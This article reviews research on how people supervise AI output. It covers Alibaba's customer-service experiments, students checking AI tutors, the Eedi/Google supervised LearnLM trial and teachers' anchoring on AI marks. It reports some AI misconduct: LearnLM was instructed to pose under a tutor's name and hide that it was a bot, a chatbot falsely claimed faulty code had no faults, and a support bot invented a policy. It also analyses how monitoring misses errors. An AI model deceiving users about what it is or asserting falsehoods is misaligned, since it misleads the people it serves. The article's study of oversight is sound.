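The chats that triggered an alert were not a random sample, even though Alibaba had randomly chosen which workers would supervise the AI system. Wang and colleagues therefore matched each of the AI system's chats with one handled by a worker without the system. They looked for chats with the same kind of problem, similar customers and workers, and similar frustration and urgency in the customer's first message.

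This makes the chats comparable at the start, but the type of takeover depends on what happened later. Suppose one customer in ten becomes frustrated no matter who serves them, and frustrated customers give an average rating of 1.5 while the others give 4. The chats with emotional alerts would contain only frustrated customers and average 1.5. The matched chats would contain the usual mix of customers and average 3.75. The AI system would appear to have lowered ratings by 2.25 points even though it had made no difference.

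The real gap of 0.93 could therefore overstate the harm from late takeovers. Workers may also have chosen to step in where they thought they could still help, which would make early takeovers look more effective than they are. A better test would randomly vary the level of frustration that triggers an alert, so that workers took over otherwise similar chats at different times.

The same problem makes the ratings of chats with no takeover more worrying. Neither the algorithms nor the worker saw a reason to step in during these chats, so they should compare well with an ordinary mix of chats, yet customers rated them 0.86 lower. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the AI system communicated, since these customers were no more likely to come back with the same issue. The researchers may well be right, but the low ratings could also come from customers who gave up.

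### Errors that set off no alarm

Neither monitoring algorithm checked whether the AI system's replies were true, so if the AI had stated a false rule and the customer had believed it, neither would have raised an alert. If Moffatt had been chatting with a system like this one, the algorithms would probably have counted the false answer about bereavement fares as a quick success.

The experiment recorded takeovers but not wrong replies, so it can't be used to calculate the share of wrong replies that workers caught. Takeovers are a poor substitute for that measure because a worker may take over when a customer is angry and miss a false statement earlier in the conversation, or may take over a chat in which everything the AI system said was correct.

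The same takeover figures are consistent with very different catch rates. Suppose the system made 100 errors and workers corrected 80% of those in the chats they took over. If the errors were spread evenly, about 65 would be in those chats and workers would correct 52. But if customers believed most of the errors and raised no objection, perhaps only 30 would be in those chats and workers would correct 24. Someone would have to read a sample of the chats that no worker took over to find out which is closer to the truth.

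### Workload

The supervisors in Alibaba's experiment had little to supervise. The 302 workers received 11,507 chats from the AI system in 17 days, or about two per worker per day. They had around three chats open at a time, most of which they handled themselves. The results therefore provide little evidence about a worker who watches 20 AI conversations at once, the kind of arrangement that would save a company much money.

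Even this light load changed how workers divided their attention. They switched away from their own chats less often than workers who had no AI system, and customers rated those chats 0.09 higher. Wang and colleagues count this as a benefit of the system, and it was one for those customers. But the number of open chats per worker had not changed, so some of the extra attention may have come from the chats the AI system was handling.

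One solution would be to have some workers only supervise. Wang and colleagues expect that these specialists would notice frustration sooner, but might lose touch with ordinary service work and become exhausted from dealing with angry customers. The experiment did not include such specialists.

A heavy workload might also lead workers to send drafts without reading them carefully, but the evidence from the drafting experiment is mixed. In a survey five months later, 67% of 834 workers said they tended to follow the assistant's suggestions when they were busy, and only 9% said they did when work was light. During the experiment, however, workers used the suggestions slightly less often when they had more chats open. Both results may be right, since having many chats open is not quite the same as being busy, and habits may have changed in five months.

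Workers who use more suggestions are not necessarily checking them less, and Shaw and Nave's time limit did not make people noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice. Checking is itself tiring. In TechRadar's *The hidden vigilance tax of AI in customer experience*, the head of a contact-centre company calls the strain of monitoring automated output a "vigilance tax".

### Pay

The workers in the supervision experiment were remote gig workers whom Alibaba paid per chat. For chats they handled entirely themselves, the company multiplied this pay by a quality bonus. For the standard problems, they received the same amount whether they or the AI system did the work, and Wang and colleagues mention no quality bonus for these chats.

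This gives workers a financial reason not to watch the AI system or take over from it. An average chat lasted a little under eight minutes, and workers had about three open at once, so they finished one roughly every two and a half minutes. If watching the AI system for a minute delayed their other work by a minute, it would cost them about 40% of the pay for one chat. Finding an error would earn them nothing extra, and taking over would mean more work for the same money.

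Workers still stepped in unprompted in 12.3% of the AI system's chats, so pay was evidently not their only motive. They may have felt responsible for the customer, or wanted to deal with a problem before it became harder to solve. The experiment did not vary pay, so it can't show how many more chats they would have taken over under a different pay scheme.

The software company in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study paid workers an hourly wage plus bonuses, which managers estimated at 20% to 40% of take-home pay. The bonuses usually depended on how many chats a worker handled per hour and how many of those they resolved. Rewarding resolved chats gives workers some reason to get answers right, but a false answer that satisfies the customer could still count as a resolution. Checking a reply takes time, so it lowers a worker's bonus unless it catches an error that would have come to light quickly.

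### Newer AI systems

All three studies used old AI systems. The software company's assistant dates from 2020, and Alibaba developed its two systems in 2023 and 2024. A current system could probably finish many of the chats that workers had to take over in August 2024. Supervisors would then step in less often, but the remaining errors could be harder to find because the obvious ones would have disappeared first.

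Alibaba's systems also worked within fixed procedures that set out what workers could offer for each common problem. A system with more freedom to write its own answers has more chances to invent a policy, as Cursor's support bot did. The results of the drafting experiment may therefore apply more to refunds and exchanges on Taobao than to companies whose rules are less standardised.

Research on newer systems comes mostly from software development. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who supervised AI agents on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't run the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others.

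These participants were active, so a log of their activity would have made their supervision look conscientious. A service company could also mistake activity for careful supervision if it judged its supervisors by how many chats they opened or how long they spent on them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most research on overseeing AI is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks. Alibaba's experiments are unusual because they covered thousands of real workers, but they have no list of which answers were wrong, which even a simple laboratory task provides.

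## Students who rely on an AI tutor's answers

Judging an AI tutor's answer takes some knowledge of what the student came to the tutor to learn. A student who doubts the tutor's explanation of standard deviation can look it up, as a service worker can look up the refund rule to check a draft, but the student may not understand the textbook well enough to see that it contradicts the tutor.

Students' knowledge also affects whether they doubt an AI tutor's answers at all. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching programming with AI, points out that fluent output can be most persuasive to learners who know the least. It cites a 2024 study of beginners in which stronger students could ignore an AI's poor suggestions, but such suggestions could lead struggling students further astray.

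An AI tutor can even persuade a student that faulty code has no mistakes. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a conversation in which a student asked a chatbot for help with an exercise on faulty code. The chatbot failed several times to correct the code, then claimed that the code had no faults and that the exercise therefore had no solution. Unlike an experienced programmer, who would suspect the chatbot, a beginner might just as easily think the exercise was wrong.

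### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Before their experiment varying the length and certainty of a chatbot's replies, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) measured how often learners notice false replies. For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, they built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics learners were studying. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adults, worked through practice problems on a site similar to the online course platform Coursera. They could use the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines as they saw fit. A button under every reply let them report a problem, and they could earn a small bonus for doing so.

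Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025), a press release from the university where the lead researcher, Tiffany Li, works. Learners whose chatbot made errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% of the same problems for learners whose chatbot made none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' confidence in their own ability.

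The 15% figure may understate how many errors were caught, because a learner could notice an error without reporting it. The scores give a rough upper limit of 38% to 50% of learners catching the error, assuming that those who caught it then did as well as learners who met no errors, and that everyone else got the problem wrong. The true figure is probably lower, since some learners must have solved a problem without noticing the chatbot's error.

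This experiment, like the team's later one, was quasi-experimental, so the groups of learners may have differed from the start. Such differences are unlikely to explain all of a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

### How the learners' checks failed

Some learners compared the chatbot's reply with what they already knew and checked further only if the two conflicted. This is efficient for someone who knows the subject, but beginners have little knowledge that a false reply could conflict with. If they already believe the same false claim, the reply will seem to confirm it.

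Other learners accepted replies because they felt the chatbot knew better, especially when the topic was new to them. They may well have been right in general, since a chatbot can be wrong quite often and still answer statistics questions better than a beginner. Learners who trusted the chatbot less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

People who had used chatbots less and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot was wrong, scores fell further among women and among learners who knew less statistics, though these groups were not necessarily worse at reporting errors. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because they divide 177 people into smaller groups.

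Li suggests that instructors might keep such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept and introduce them later, such as when students are preparing for a test. This should reduce the harm from errors, but the students who most need an explanation would go without the chatbot.

### Learners who improved on false feedback

At the same 2025 conference, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues reported a seemingly opposite result in *When LLMs Hallucinate*. They randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, which all worked on twelve maths problems. The first group received accurate AI-written feedback. The second received feedback that contained errors half the time, the third received feedback that always contained errors, and the fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking the same questions before and after each lesson.

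Learners who received accurate feedback improved more than those who received none, and so did learners whose feedback was always wrong. Those who received only wrong feedback also took longer and felt more confused than learners without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors and therefore thought harder about the problems. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve significantly more than those who received none.

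This explanation is plausible because a learner who realises that all the feedback is unreliable can stop believing it and work the problem out, whereas someone who gets a mixture has to judge each piece. However, the experiment did not test whether extra thought caused the improvement. Learners could also have benefited from the correct parts of feedback that contained an error. The lack of a significant gain in the mixed group also does not prove that mixed feedback is worse than feedback that is always wrong.

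Learners who already knew more maths were better at recognising false feedback as inaccurate, but prior knowledge did not significantly change the effect of the feedback on learning. (The published summary contradicts itself on how useful learners found the false feedback.)

### Students who ignored good advice

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, concluded that students in a real study programme did not overrely on AI. They replaced students' usual human study partners with ChatGPT (GPT-4) for the first half hour of some sessions at a private American university in autumn 2023. They analysed 182 students' 315 conversations, each about one quiz problem in maths, physics, chemistry, economics or public health.

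Zheng and colleagues classified each conversation by whether ChatGPT's answers were correct, whether they addressed the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the student then got the quiz problem right. Students ignored correct, relevant advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, but followed incorrect advice and got it wrong in only 13. The researchers took this as a sign that students were thinking critically.

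But the students had many more opportunities to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice:

| | Correct, relevant advice (212) | Incorrect advice (56) |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed it and got the problem right** | 65 | 17 |
| **Followed it and got the problem wrong** | 66 | 13 |
| **Ignored it and got the problem right** | 35 | 9 |
| **Ignored it and got the problem wrong** | 46 | 17 |

(In the other 47 conversations, ChatGPT's answers were correct but irrelevant.)

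The 46 failures are 22% of the conversations with good advice, and the 13 failures are 23% of those with bad advice, so students made the two mistakes about equally often when they had the chance. Including students who eventually got the problem right, students followed 54% of the incorrect advice and 62% of the correct, relevant advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These students did not rely heavily on ChatGPT, but they were little better than chance at telling its good advice from its bad advice.

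The categories are also rough. A newer model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer was correct, relevant and followed. It agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, but the experts labelled only 30 conversations. A conversation also counted as incorrect if ChatGPT contradicted itself. In one, it calculated (1536 − 16384)/24 first as −617.00 and then as −618.67. The second figure is right, so a student could have followed this "incorrect" advice to a correct answer. Such cases may explain why students who followed incorrect advice got the problem right at least as often as those who followed correct advice.

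About half of the students who followed correct, relevant advice from ChatGPT still got the problem wrong. In one conversation where ChatGPT made no errors, a student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and got the right one, heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently because they hadn't converted degrees Celsius to kelvins.

### Programming and engineering students

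Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, gave 14 problems, each with a chatbot's suggestion, to 50 students who had some experience with the programming language Python. Six suggestions contained deliberate mistakes, such as a wrong loop condition or a missing parenthesis. Students who knew more about programming handled more of the suggestions appropriately, as did those who were more confident in their programming or enjoyed thinking problems through.

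Programming knowledge mainly seemed to help students accept good suggestions. Students with more of it rejected fewer good suggestions, with a correlation of −0.44. But none of the traits measured beforehand significantly predicted how many flawed suggestions a student followed. With only 50 students, a correlation had to reach about 0.28 to be significant, so knowledge may offer some protection that the experiment was too small to detect.

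Students who followed more flawed suggestions tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards and to be more satisfied with it. Pitts and colleagues suspect a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted suggestion increases trust and makes the next one easier to accept. But they measured trust in this chatbot only at the end, so students may instead have trusted and liked it more because they missed its errors. Either way, satisfaction scores could mislead a school about its tutor or a company about its chatbot.

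The most encouraging result comes from Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*. They asked 38 engineering students to judge four solutions by GPT-5.1 to problems in mechanics and electromagnetism. Two of the solutions were wrong. Students accepted wrong solutions only 7.9% of the time, but rejected right ones 21.1% of the time. (One sentence in the paper describes the pattern the other way round, but the counts are clear.)

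Each student saw only two wrong solutions, and the 7.9% comes from six mistakes, so it could be quite different with other problems. Students who used AI more often were worse at judging the solutions. Frequent use might make people less careful, or students who find the subject difficult might use AI more.

Deutsch and Oca asked GPT-5.1 a set of standard physics questions 100 times each. On two of the mechanics questions, it chose the same wrong answer every time. A student who checked such an answer by asking again would probably take the repetition as confirmation.

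### Why the results differ

The engineering students rejected 92% of wrong solutions, while Li and colleagues' learners reported about 15% of errors. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. The engineering students' only task was to decide whether each solution was correct. Li and colleagues' learners were trying to solve practice problems, and had to suspect an error before the report button or the bonus could help them. Ordinary homework is more like the second task.

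The engineering students had all taken or were taking a relevant course, so they also knew more about their subject than Li and colleagues' participants, who were learning introductory statistics. But people familiar with a subject can still miss many errors. Deutsch and Oca cite a study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in which participants missed errors in nearly 40% of cases, and often preferred ChatGPT's explanations to correct human answers because ChatGPT's were clear and sounded professional.

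Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examines GPT-4's feedback on a mock statistics exam in Munich. Several students correctly wrote that people spend 0.3021 euros more on holidays for each extra euro of household income. GPT-4 marked this wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents. This is frustrating, but most students would see that the two amounts are nearly the same.

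In another exercise, a variable recorded only whether a household had any children, but the feedback treated it as the number of children. A student could notice the error only if they understood the variable. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about errors like this, which can introduce a false concept without the student noticing. They think an error the student does notice might even strengthen learning, which would fit Steinbach and colleagues' results.

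How often an AI tutor makes errors may also matter. Learners who received only false feedback had far more chances to discover that it was unreliable than a student whose tutor makes one mistake in an evening.

None of these experiments varied all three factors (the type of error, the learner's knowledge and the instruction to check answers), so we can't tell how much each contributes. A useful test would show the same errors to beginners and more advanced students, and ask only some students in each group to judge every answer.

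### How often AI tutors are wrong in practice

Most of the experiments had a much higher error rate than a school would accept. Pitts and colleagues made 43% of the suggestions wrong, and half of the solutions in Deutsch and Oca's experiment were wrong. Early chatbots were not much more accurate. KQED describes a 2024 paper in which ChatGPT's methods and answers to algebra and statistics problems were wrong about a third of the time.

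Studies of students using AI tutors have generally found lower rates. One of the newest is by Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026), in *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, who recorded 23 German schoolchildren aged 9 to 13. The children talked to a voice version of Google's Gemini while they built simple programs in Scratch, a visual programming language for beginners. The studies count errors in different ways:

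| | AI system | When students used it | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | GPT-4 | Autumn 2023 | 18% of conversations |
| Herklotz and colleagues | GPT-4 | January 2024 | 7% of feedback on exam answers |
| *EduWild* | Mostly Claude models | February 2025 to July 2026 | 10% of conversations |
| Jacobs and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | December 2025 | 17% of replies about the task |

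The error rate per reply is lower than the rate per conversation because a conversation contains several replies. In *EduWild*, the typical conversation had seven messages, about half from the chatbot. If errors were spread evenly, roughly 3% of replies would be wrong. Better instructions can lower the error rate. In a test with 200 college students, *EduWild* added general instructions to teachers' chatbots, and the share of conversations with false content fell from 10.3% to 2.1%.

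*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, also found that an AI tutor was a trustworthy source of instruction. But human experts supervised the tutor, so the result doesn't show how students would do without that supervision.

An AI tutor's average error rate can hide which students receive the most faulty feedback. Herklotz and colleagues found mistakes in 11% of the feedback on students' wrong answers, but in less than 3% of the feedback on right ones, even though lecturers had given the system the correct solutions. The feedback was therefore less reliable for the students who needed correction, who were probably also less able to notice its mistakes.

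These rates also mostly leave out pupils' mistakes that the tutor fails to point out. When a child's program contained an error that the tutor should have addressed, Gemini missed it in 61.5% of its replies. One child complained that when told about a fault, the tutor said that was great. Before the lessons, a researcher had tested the tutor in a quiet room with typical errors inserted into the programs, and it missed only 15.7%. The classroom used a slightly newer version of the model, so the higher miss rate there wasn't due to an older model. A school that relied on a test like this would have greatly underestimated how often the tutor would miss its pupils' errors.

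The children rarely challenged the tutor. Their typical prompt was six words long, and the most common was "yes". Only 4.4% of their prompts corrected the tutor, and that figure includes complaints about its tone or speed. They had heard in a video that the tutor could be wrong, yet nine of the 23 said they trusted its answers to always be correct. The children could test its answers by running the program and seeing whether the cat on the screen walked in a square, whereas a student given a false explanation of a statistical concept often has no similar way to check it.

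As tutors improve, students' doubts will more often be mistaken. Suppose a tutor gets 3% of its answers wrong, and its students judge them as accurately as the engineering students did. Out of 100 answers, they would reject about 3 wrong ones and 20 right ones. Students who checked every answer they rejected would find the tutor was right almost seven times out of eight, which would give them a good reason to stop checking.

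## Tutors and teachers who review AI output

A qualified teacher can see mistakes in an AI tutor's message that a student would miss, and correct them before the student reads it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a trial of this arrangement that Google and Eedi, a British online maths platform, ran in five UK secondary schools in May and June 2025.

The trial involved 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, and 165 students aged 13 to 15. When they got the first question in a unit wrong, 91 of the students received a pre-written hint and the other 74 had an online chat. For each chat session, the platform chose at random whether a tutor worked alone or supervised LearnLM, a Google model specialised for teaching. In supervised sessions, LearnLM drafted each message and the tutor approved, edited or replaced it. Tutors had to revise each draft until they would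 be satisfied to send it as their own.

Students could not tell the two kinds of session apart. LearnLM was instructed to use a tutor's name and not to reveal to students that it was a bot. Students had agreed to take part knowing that tutors might use AI, but only the tutor knew which messages an AI had drafted, so checking for AI errors was entirely the tutor's job.

### What the students learned

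The table shows success rates after each kind of help. Each range in brackets has a 95% probability of containing the true rate under the researchers' statistical model.

| | Pre-written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% (63.8–66.9) | 91.2% (88.5–93.6) | 93.0% (90.4–95.3) |
| Got any later question in the unit right, including the second try | 86.8% (85.7–88.0) | 94.9% (92.6–96.8) | 95.4% (93.1–97.1) |
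| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% (54.2–58.2) | 60.7% (55.8–65.4) | 66.2% (61.1–71.2) |

The last row's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors attracted the most attention. Its range is −1.4 to +12.4 points, so supervised LearnLM was probably better, but the trial was too small to rule out no difference. Bibi Groot, who co-led the research, suggests in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the human tutors tended to fix a misconception quickly, while LearnLM asked students to explain their thinking.

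Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes* presents the trial as a sign that AI can be a reliable instructional tool "on its own", citing the tutors' approval rate, although no students in the trial used LearnLM without a tutor.

### What the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) unedited. The share rises to 76.4% if it includes messages in which tutors changed only one or two characters, nearly always to remove or change an emoji. The median change in the 926 messages they edited or rewrote was 59 characters.

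Tutors most often edited messages to fix the pacing, which accounted for 44.3% of edits. LearnLM was instructed to teach through questions, and it often kept asking them after the student had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% of edits adjusted the tone, for example by greeting a student the tutor had helped before. These edits are evidence of real oversight, since the tutors noticed students losing patience and acted on it.

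The paper's main text gives pacing and tone as the two primary reasons for tutors' edits. According to an appendix, 33.6% of edits, or about 311 messages, improved "factual or contextual clarity". In one of these, the tutor replaced LearnLM's question about what subtracting 0 from 20 meant in this context with one about how many students were in the class. LearnLM's question wasn't wrong, but it could easily have confused a student who was already stuck.

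### Where the five errors came from

The paper reports only five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts. Two misstated the student's chosen answer, one referred to three numbers when there were two, one contained stray Chinese characters, and one gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2. The tutor corrected that 2 to a 3, a one-character edit, so the draft also counts towards the 76.4% that tutors approved with "zero or minimal edits".

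The paper describes an audit of all the drafts, but the steps in its methods section and appendix cover only the 926 drafts that tutors changed. A Google model first sorted pairs of original and edited messages by the apparent reason for the edit. Researchers refined the categories, and two expert tutors then reviewed the pairs and flagged anything false or harmful. All five errors come from edited drafts. Nothing in these steps suggests that anyone checked the 2,691 unedited drafts for errors, so the count probably leaves out any errors the tutors missed.

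The 0.1% figure is therefore best read as a minimum. It also doesn't show what share of errors the tutors caught, because it counts only errors in messages that a tutor edited. If the tutors missed five errors, they caught half, and if they missed 45, they caught 10%. Even with 45 missed, only 1.4% of the drafts would have contained an error. So LearnLM's drafts could have been very good while the tutors caught few of the errors in them.

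The tutors seem to have read the drafts carefully. They changed a quarter of them, and someone who only skimmed would probably have missed an error in a single digit. LearnLM also had an easier task than a general chatbot, since it received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception. But the paper doesn't report whether tutors approved drafts more often as the seven weeks went on or when they had more chats open, either of which might have indicated lighter review.

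Reading a random sample of the unedited drafts would help show how many errors the tutors missed. If a sample of 300 contained no errors, the researchers could be about 95% confident that the error rate among unedited drafts was below 1%, which would mean fewer than 27 missed errors. Planting errors in the drafts would test more directly whether tutors catch them.

### How much time a tutor has for each draft

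Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM's most useful feature was that it let them support several students at once. Google and Eedi later tested this informally, with six tutors tutoring and six playing students. New sessions started every minute until a tutor asked for help or left a student waiting for more than a minute.

| | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous sessions | 2.3 | 3.5 |
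| Average length of a session | 3.9 minutes | 5.1 minutes |
| Sessions per hour | 35.4 | 41.2 |
| Cost per session | £0.997 | £0.861 |

At 41.2 sessions an hour, a tutor has about 87 seconds for each session, compared with 102 seconds when working alone. A typical supervised session had about eight turns. If four to eight of these were LearnLM's, the tutor had 11 to 22 seconds for each one, including reading the student's reply and making any edits. That may be enough for a one-line message about school maths, but it would be short for a longer explanation. The test, which did not count errors, pushed tutors to their limit, so an ordinary lesson would leave more time.

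The cost figures also show why a company might want to drop the review. LearnLM's computing cost was about a third of a penny per session, so nearly all of the £0.861 session cost went to the tutor. Having tutors supervise LearnLM saved only 14% over tutors working alone, whereas removing the tutors would save almost the whole cost.

### The second trial and what comes after it

Eedi and Google ran a larger trial in ten UK secondary schools in 2026. Eedi's *Launched* reports 1,525 students, more than the 1,200 in the registered plan, *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). Each student stayed in one of four groups and took an independent maths test before and after. One group received pre-written material, another had human tutors, and the other two had an AI tutor. In one of the AI groups, the tutor also had information on the student's past performance and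 misconceptions. A human tutor reviewed every AI message in both AI groups.

Eedi expected results by September 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December. The results should give a better estimate of whether supervised AI tutoring works, but they won't show what the supervision adds, because the trial again had no group with an unsupervised AI tutor. The registered outcomes also don't include how many wrong drafts tutors caught.

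Eedi already plans to review fewer of its AI tutor's messages. Groot described a move from checking every message to letting the tutor run independently and alerting a human moderator when a conversation goes off track. The next trial seems to go in this direction. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026) registers a study of about 15,000 pupils that began in September 2026. An AI tutor opens a conversation after a wrong answer, and a human tutor joins when a student asks for help. The registration does not mention anyone reviewing the AI's messages, though someone may still do so.

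A student who believes a false explanation has no reason to ask for a person, and neither does a customer who believes a false refund rule. The change may still be sensible if errors are as rare as Eedi thinks, but the five-error count is weak evidence that they are.

Trials without reviewers provide better support. *StudentBench* (2026) compared 13 AI tutors working without human supervision with live human tutors. Among 2,383 participants preparing for the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, both produced statistically equivalent gains. But Tes' *AI tutors ‘less effective’ than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports a study that found AI tutors less effective than human teachers and one AI tool struggling to give high-quality feedback. Average gains also don't measure how many students an AI tutor misled.

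The British government's AI tutoring scheme could reach 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year. The Department for Education's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools* said that companies would test their tutors in schools "under teacher supervision". One teacher with 30 pupils could not read every message, so this supervision would have to be much lighter than the review in Eedi's trials.

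### Tutors who saw wrong labels

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, measured how often tutors follow an AI system when it is wrong, which the Eedi trial did not measure. Their 95 participants, 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online, judged whether examples of a tutor's praise were effective. They were taught that effective praise is specific and recognises effort instead of talent. GPT-4 labelled each example as effective or not, and the researchers chose the examples so that 20% of the labels were wrong.

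Participants worked with no AI label, a label alone, and labels with written reasoning, highlighted phrases or both. The first row of the table shows how often they made the same mistakes as the AI when they had not seen its label.

| | Tutors wrong when the AI was wrong | Others wrong when the AI was wrong | Tutors wrong when the AI was right | Others wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
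| No label | 51.6% | 53.6% | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Label only | 66.0% | 75.5% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| Label and reasoning | 75.0% | 79.7% | 15.6% | 11.5% |
| Label and highlighting | 65.4% | 79.2% | 20.2% | 9.9% |
| Label, highlighting and reasoning | 71.8% | 83.9% | 16.0% | 8.3% |

When the AI gave only a label, tutors agreed with 66.0% of its wrong labels and the other participants agreed with 75.5%. People got more than half of these examples wrong even without the AI, and seeing its label raised the error rate by about 14 percentage points for tutors and 22 for the others.

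The tutors rejected more of the wrong labels than the other participants did, but they also rejected more of the right ones. They were hardly better at telling the two apart. Tutors accepted right labels about 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 11 points for the others. They differed mainly in being more sceptical of every label, which made them less accurate because the AI was right 80% of the time. Across all conditions, tutors judged 71.2% of examples correctly, compared with 74.7% for the others.

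Written reasoning made both groups more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. With it, tutors would accept about two more wrong labels and reject four fewer right ones out of every 100. The resulting small gain in accuracy is not statistically significant, and the change is a loss if the tutor's job is to catch errors. Tutors also spent longer on each example, 10.3 seconds instead of 5.9.

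These tutors had an average age of 22 and were no better than the other participants at judging praise without AI. The experts who set the correct answers also disagreed about some examples. A maths teacher is better placed to recognise a false step in a calculation, so the 66% figure shouldn't be applied to the Eedi tutors. It does show that tutor training isn't enough if it doesn't make people better at the particular judgement they have to check.

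### When the tutor leads

An AI system can instead advise a tutor who runs the conversation. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of such a system with more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students from underserved communities. The system models how an expert would think about the student's difficulty and offers the tutor guidance during the session.

Students whose tutors had the system were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. For students of lower-rated tutors, the gain was 9 points. An analysis of over 350,000 messages showed that the system led tutors to ask more probing questions and give generic praise less often. It cost about $20 per tutor per year.

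This arrangement has an advantage for oversight, because a tutor running the conversation may already have an idea of what the student needs to compare a suggestion with. A supervisor reading a finished draft can more easily approve it without forming a view. But the students who gained most had lower-rated tutors, who may be the least able to spot a bad suggestion. The reported results cover learning and teaching style, but not how often tutors followed wrong advice. Tutor CoPilot also still needs one tutor for each conversation, so it offers a school better tutoring without the savings that make unsupervised AI attractive.

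### When teachers see an AI mark first

Teachers review numerical AI judgements most often when marking. People's own estimates tend to shift towards a number they have already seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,339 Greek teachers saw a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the student's five answers were correct. The suggested mark was too harsh for some teachers' student work, which had four correct answers and deserved an 8, and too lenient for others', which had only one and deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that an AI system had suggested the mark and half that a colleague had.

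| | Fair mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion too harsh | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Suggestion too lenient | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of the error in a harsh mark uncorrected when they thought the mark came from an AI system. The difference was an estimated 22% after adjusting for teachers' characteristics and about 14% in the simple averages. For lenient marks, where teachers thought the mark came from made no reliable difference.

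The effect of the AI label is small compared with the errors that remained under both labels. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have been 3 points out. On average, teachers were still out by roughly 1.5 to 2 points, although the list in front of them made the fair mark easy to work out. They had little at stake, as no real student was affected and their only reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. But if teachers correct a colleague's wrong marks just as incompletely, an AI system's wrong marks can get through review even if the system is not unusually persuasive.

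No group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from seeing the suggested 5. Two registered experiments include such a group. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* compares teachers who see no AI mark, an AI mark, or an AI mark with an explanation. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, some teachers mark alone, while others use a chatbot or an assistant that gives either fair or harsh guidance.

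Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers let harsh AI marks stand because they saw the harsh AI grader as competent. This is doubtful, since they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, and they asked about ability only after the teachers had given their marks. The effect seemed strongest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or were confident with technology, but the differences between some of these groups are uncertain.

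An experiment in another field measured anchoring more directly. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) recorded pathology experts' own estimates, showed them an AI system's estimate and let them revise. It used a standard measure:

**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

A score of 0 means that the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means that they adopted its estimate. The average was 0.51, so experts moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate, whether this made their own better or worse. They moved further under time pressure.

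### Which way AI marks are wrong

The harsh marks in the Greek experiment matter more because some real AI graders are also harsh. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays an average of 66.3 out of 100, while AI systems gave 52.4. A marking scheme raised the AI average only to 53.6, but adding five essays as examples of the standard raised it to 64.0. If a teacher would have given an essay 66 but moved halfway towards an AI mark of 52, the student would get 59, a lower second instead of an upper second at a British university.

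*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) found a similar failure in computer science exams, where AI graders sometimes gave far too little credit to students who had made a good-faith attempt. Testing only one version of the grader's instructions would not reveal the problem, so a school could check an AI grader's average accuracy and still miss it.

Other AI graders make different errors. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (AlGhamdi, 2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6's marks on 20 handwritten university exams with a teacher's. The marks correlated closely (0.97), but the AI's were too high by an average of 0.68 out of 20. It did worst on drawings, and AlGhamdi concludes that teachers should still decide cases near a grade boundary.

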